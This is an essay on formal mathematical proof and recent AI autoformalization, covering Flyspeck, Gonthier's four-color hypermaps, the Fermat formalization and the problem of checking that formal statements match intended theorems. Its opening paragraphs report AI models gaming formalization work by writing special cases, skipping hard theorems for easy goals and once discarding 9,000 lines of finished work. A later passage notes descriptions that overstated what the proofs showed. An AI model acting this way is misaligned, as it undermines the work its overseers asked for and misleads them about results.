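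The subscription fee does not include Urban's time. The model sometimes wrote a special case instead of a general definition, or avoided hard theorems by jumping between easy ones. Once it threw away 9,000 lines of finished work. Urban kept adding rules to an instruction file to prevent such behavior, and by January the file was in its fourteenth version.

A later project finished the book in another proof assistant. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 85,472 lines covering all 39 sections without gaps, after 24 active days. That is ten pages a day, or under two and a half hours a page even if the model ran around the clock. At Hales's benchmark rate, the book would have taken nearly five work-years. About 83% of the interaction was automated, and people stepped in mainly to correct recurring problems, such as the model picking out the easy goals.

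Research mathematics came next. In March 2026 Math Inc. announced a formal version of the proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators that a known packing of balls in 24 dimensions is the densest possible. It had about 500,000 lines, as many as Flyspeck, and came about a week after the company announced a formal proof for 8 dimensions. In May a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

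A formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, says that early on, the many copies of Claude working in parallel lost track of the project's overall state as it grew. The team then moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which stores the proof as a network of theorems and shows which ones still need work.

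Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof follows a 1995 exposition of the original argument and tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was true. He thinks the formalization matters for its speed, since it covered thousands of pages of literature in 11 days.

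The price is less clear. Buzzard's grant was £1 million over five years, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. According to the Chinese report, the model produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which AI models read and write. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000, not counting the cost of the text the model had to read.

AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Hales gave as an example of what automatic provers could not attempt. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, which tightly limits how irregularly the primes are spread. Levent Alpöge published the proof, written in Lean, in November 2026, as Breitner recounts. There was no ordinary proof to transcribe, so Hales's benchmark doesn't apply to it and it has no de Bruijn factor in the original sense.

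### What the week per page still measures

A page count still roughly indicates how much mathematics a project covers. Hales's figure of one week per page was mostly for transcription, and AI now does most of that work. At a dollar a page, his 100,000 pages would cost $100,000 in model fees, less than a hundredth of his $15 million figure.

On September 8 Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate "all known math into formal code", and asked people to imagine the next trillion lines. At Urban's price, a trillion lines would cost about $770 million. That price was for textbook topology, and research mathematics may well cost more per line. Somebody also has to check, store and maintain the result.

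Checking alone can take a lot of computing time. The Fermat proof has a little over five times as many lines as Mathlib but takes nearly twenty times as long to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores. AI-written proofs tend to be much longer than they need to be. Pruning reduced the 24-dimensional sphere packing proof from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. If the Fermat proof shrank in the same proportion, it would still be more than twice the size of Mathlib.

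A formal proof needs maintenance for as long as anyone wants to use it. After Flyspeck ended, Harrison changed how HOL Light's library defines limits, and the proof scripts had to change too. The collaborators had also stated most of their lemmas only as generally as the Kepler conjecture required, which saved time but made the lemmas less useful for anything else. A kernel checks whether a new lemma is correct, but not whether it is general enough or whether the next user will be able to find it.

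Formalization has done little to reduce the work of reading a proof to understand it. Someone who read one line of the Fermat proof per second, eight hours a day, would need about 465 days. Buzzard's project therefore continues. He had promised his funders to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document through which people can explore the modern proof of the theorem. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

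## What the companion essays added and how readers responded

In his companion essay, Georges Gonthier describes formalizing the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. He did this mainly to see what such a system could do, and was surprised to find new mathematics along the way. He argues that having to state every logical step of a proof forces the writer to find out why it works, and he suggests that this might be the most promising aspect of formal proof.

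### How Gonthier described a map without drawing it

The proof that Gonthier followed uses a list of 633 configurations, small groups of neighboring regions. It shows that any smallest map needing a fifth color would contain one of them. It also shows that no such map can contain one, because a four-coloring of a slightly smaller map can always be adjusted and extended to the whole. Checking this for a single large configuration can involve about 20 million cases.

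In 2000 Gonthier set out to verify just part of the computer code used to prove the four-color theorem. He succeeded, but he had shown only that the code matched his formal description of what it should do, and that description could still be wrong. He concluded that he had to formalize the entire theorem.

A formal proof can't rely on a drawing, so where most accounts of the proof use graphs drawn in the plane, Gonthier used a structure called a hypermap. Each corner of each region contains a point called a dart. Three functions move between the darts: f goes to the next corner of the same region, n goes to the next corner around the same meeting point, and e crosses an edge. Applying f, then n, then e always leads back to the starting dart. Repeating any one function also leads back eventually, so each region is a cycle of f, each meeting point a cycle of n, and each edge a cycle of e.

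Let E, N and F be the numbers of these cycles, D the number of darts and C the number of separate pieces. Gonthier calls a hypermap planar if

E + N + F = D + 2C.

A triangle drawn on a sheet of paper has three edges, three meeting points and two regions, the inside and the outside. Each region has three corners, so there are six darts, and 3 + 3 + 2 = 6 + 2. A program can therefore establish that a map is planar by making the same counts.

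Gonthier's work with hypermaps led him to a version of the Jordan curve theorem that, as far as he knew, gave a new definition of planarity. In one part of the proof, the formal argument was simpler than the informal one it was based on. In *Four-color hypermaps*, a note on the issue's cover picture, Casselman considered this typical, saying that preparing a proof for a computer very often makes the original clearer to people too.

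The insight took a lot of human work. Gonthier needed a few years to sort out the graph theory, but only a few months, part-time, to formalize the check of 20 million cases. AI now does much of this work, so it is less clear who gains the understanding. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people who formalize mathematics understand it better and that their formalizations are a record of that understanding. His argument fits hypermaps well, but it fits the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem less well, since Kevin Buzzard thought that proof told mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem.

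### Harrison and the social process of proof

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result. The three thought that proofs of a computer program's correctness could never earn the same trust, because they are too long and dull for anyone to do this with them.

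Harrison granted that people can't reasonably check or discuss such proofs. He thought this showed that the social process was inadequate and that machines should do the checking. He called the process "an anachronism to be swept away by formalization" and compared it to the way the Greeks settled scientific questions before empiricism.

He gave examples of the social process failing. J. E. Littlewood and a co-author lost a plus sign in an *Annals* paper, which turned a sum into a product. They then built an argument on the false formula, though the final result was true. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem for a decade before anyone found the flaw. A book from the 1930s has 130 pages listing the errors that major mathematicians made up to 1900. These cases show that the social process misses errors, but they don't show how often it does.

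Elsewhere in the essay, Harrison hoped only for "supplementing, or even partly replacing" peer review. This milder aim fits the rest of his argument better. He points out that an ordinary proof has to both convince readers and help them understand, and that these aims can conflict because conviction depends on details and understanding depends on the larger ideas. Once a machine has checked the details, an author can concentrate on the ideas. But a proof assistant can't judge whether the explanation is clear or the theorem is worth having, so people still have to.

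A version of the social objection has returned with AI-written proofs. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knew them to be true until he had studied them himself. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know most of the refereed theorems they cite either. One advantage of trusting Lean over referees is that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

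Harrison also wanted to extend proof to chips and software, which engineers mostly check by testing. A program is correct only if it works for every input, and tests cover only some inputs. Mathematicians know the danger of generalizing from examples. Fermat conjectured that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime because it is prime for n from 0 to 4, but for n = 5 it is divisible by 641.

Harrison worked at Intel, where a mistake in the Pentium processor's division circuit had cost an estimated $500 million. His job included proving that Intel's methods for basic arithmetic were correct, which required theorems from real analysis and number theory. He therefore saw formalizing pure mathematics and verifying chips as parts of the same work.

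### Wiedijk's count, and where the four disagree

Freek Wiedijk's guide includes a progress report based on a list of 100 well-known theorems. People had formalized 80 of them in at least one system, including 69 in HOL Light and 45 in Mizar, with some done in both. No system had all 80, so anyone who wanted to use them together would have had to translate or redo some of the proofs.

Wiedijk called formal mathematics the third revolution in mathematics, after the introduction of proof by the Greeks and of rigor in the nineteenth century. He predicted that most mathematicians would one day regard mathematics as definitive only if it was fully formalized. But he said the tools were not yet ready for most mathematicians.

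The four authors treated refereeing differently. At his most forceful, Harrison favored eliminating it, while Hales was mainly concerned with proofs that referees had been unable to verify. Wiedijk expected mathematicians to raise their own standard of proof over time. Gonthier did not discuss refereeing.

Hales hoped automation would reduce the labor of transcribing a page, while Harrison wanted procedures that settle routine questions within a proof and programs that display the same proof at several levels of detail.

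Gonthier avoided writing out inferences by proving once that a program for checking configurations gives correct answers, and then running the program. His proof for a configuration with 20 million cases has two lines, one citing the correctness theorem and one running the program. HOL Light would have to spell out every inference. Gonthier's method requires a more complicated kernel, because the kernel has to run programs.

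Unlike the others, Gonthier stresses understanding as the main benefit of formal proof. Hales has kept to his own view, writing in his October 2026 guest post that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization."

### Attention in 2008 and adoption later

The American Mathematical Society promoted the issue with a press release, which someone forwarded to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence as *The Sequencing of the Mathematical Genome* (2008). The release suggested that we "may be close to seeing how computers, rather than humans, would do mathematics." This was a much stronger claim than Hales made, since he put automatic provers at the level of undergraduate homework. Hales had also compared a genome to 100,000 pages of core mathematics, but the release compared one to formal proofs of "all of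 the central theorems in mathematics".

Eldavojohn (2008) repeated the genome line in *Achieving Mathematical Proofs Via Computers*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot that drew 209 comments. One reader asked how anyone would decide which theorems are central, and eldavojohn suggested starting with those that other theorems rely on most.

Many of the comments were about Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which has little bearing on the proposal because, as the first commenter pointed out, it limits what anyone can prove from a given set of axioms, with or without a computer. Harrison's essay explains the limits that do apply. A program can always check whether a given formal proof is valid, but no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A program can try every possible proof in turn and will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end.

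Rehmeyer (2008) covered the subject for *Science News* in *How to (Really) Trust a Mathematical Proof*. She reported, accurately as it turned out, that Hales was about halfway through Flyspeck after ten work-years. She also wrote, incorrectly, that Harrison had checked HOL Light's code with other proof checkers; he had used HOL Light itself. Gonthier told her that, with experience, coding a proof took little more effort than typesetting an ordinary article. He said the hard part was teaching the computer what a beginning graduate student knows, much of which nobody writes down. He thought ordinary mathematicians might start formalizing their proofs within the decade.

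A scientist's blog, Sciencehouse, also recommended the issue to its readers, but the post's author was a friend of Hales who had recruited him to Pittsburgh. A press release, a news article, a forum thread and this post show that the issue attracted some attention outside the field. They are very little evidence of what mathematicians in general thought of it.

Specialists continued to use Hales's essay, including Avigad and Harrison in 2014 and Buzzard in 2024. Wider adoption of formal proof came through Lean. According to Hales, Jeremy Avigad was Lean's first user and ran a seminar on it in 2015, and Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib two years later. So some mathematicians began within Gonthier's decade, but formalizing their own papers did not become practical for most until AI could do much of the work. In November 2026, Buzzard introduced Taylor's guide to doing this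 and wrote that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, several of them leaders of the Lean community, support large-scale formalization but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely cause lasting damage.

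### Whether a formal statement says what its author meant

Harrison noted two gaps that no proof about a computer system can close. The physical machine may not behave like the mathematical model of it, and the formal specification may not capture what people wanted. Pure mathematics has no physical machine to model, but it still has the second gap, because a formal statement may differ from the theorem its author intended.

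Gonthier worked hard to narrow this gap. After proving a version of the four-color theorem about hypermaps, he realized that a skeptic would still have to work through technical definitions to see that it was the four-color theorem. So he proved a second version about regions of the plane, which needs far fewer definitions. Buzzard, on the Xena blog, gives figures for two recent statements that, by contrast, depend on many definitions.

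| Statement | Lines of definitions behind it |
|---|---|
| Four-color theorem for hypermaps | 5,000 |
| Four-color theorem for the plane | About 140 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 |

The last two figures exclude definitions already in Mathlib, which human experts have checked. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

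A short statement can be wrong too. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepts as a properly formed statement:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof of it could pass the kernel. The same reasoning gives some support to the formal statement of the classification. Buzzard considers the proof in the company Axiom's code by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a proof would not reveal that a statement is too weak. If someone defined "simple group" too narrowly, the theorem would cover fewer groups and still be provable.

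Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard saw no reason to expect the results to fail further checks. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

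Buzzard proposes four tests for such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them in an audit of the 26 Lean proofs on its own website. The tests check whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Six kernels accepted all 26 proofs, but thirteen of the website's descriptions overstated what the proofs showed. In this small sample from one site, the kernels were far more reliable than the English descriptions.

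Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. One lemma shows that two solutions must be the same. On the way, the paper bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures by

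(C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)].

Here C is a constant, R sets the size of the region considered, and B measures how much the two velocities differ there. The bound in the Lean code is

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

The last terms agree once C/R is multiplied out, but the Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how steeply the difference in velocity changes from place to place. The paper's bound does not follow from the Lean bound. The paper also cites a known theorem at this step, which the Lean code avoids.

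Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean code as a check of the written proof. They accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But an AI model that formalizes a paper keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If a step in the paper is false, the model has to prove the result another way, and the error stays in the paper. They give an example in which AI turned an incorrect written proof into a correct Lean proof. This does not affect a mathematician who cites only the Navier-Stokes theorem, but one who uses the paper's bound is relying on a step that Lean never checked.

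They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which human translators face too, is in general harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. The result concerns the hardest possible texts, so it gives little indication of how often AI mistranslates actual papers.

All this weakens one of Hales's reasons for trusting formal proofs, that formalization starts from an ordinary proof and adds more checking. Gonthier and Hales had to work through the written arguments for the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture in order to formalize them. But an AI model can produce a paper and its Lean code before anyone has read either, and sometimes there is no written proof to begin with, as with the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel still checks every step of the formal proof, which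 may well justify more confidence in the theorem than a referee could. But people have to read the formal statement and its definitions to know which theorem was proved, and they have to check the written proof separately if they want to rely on it.
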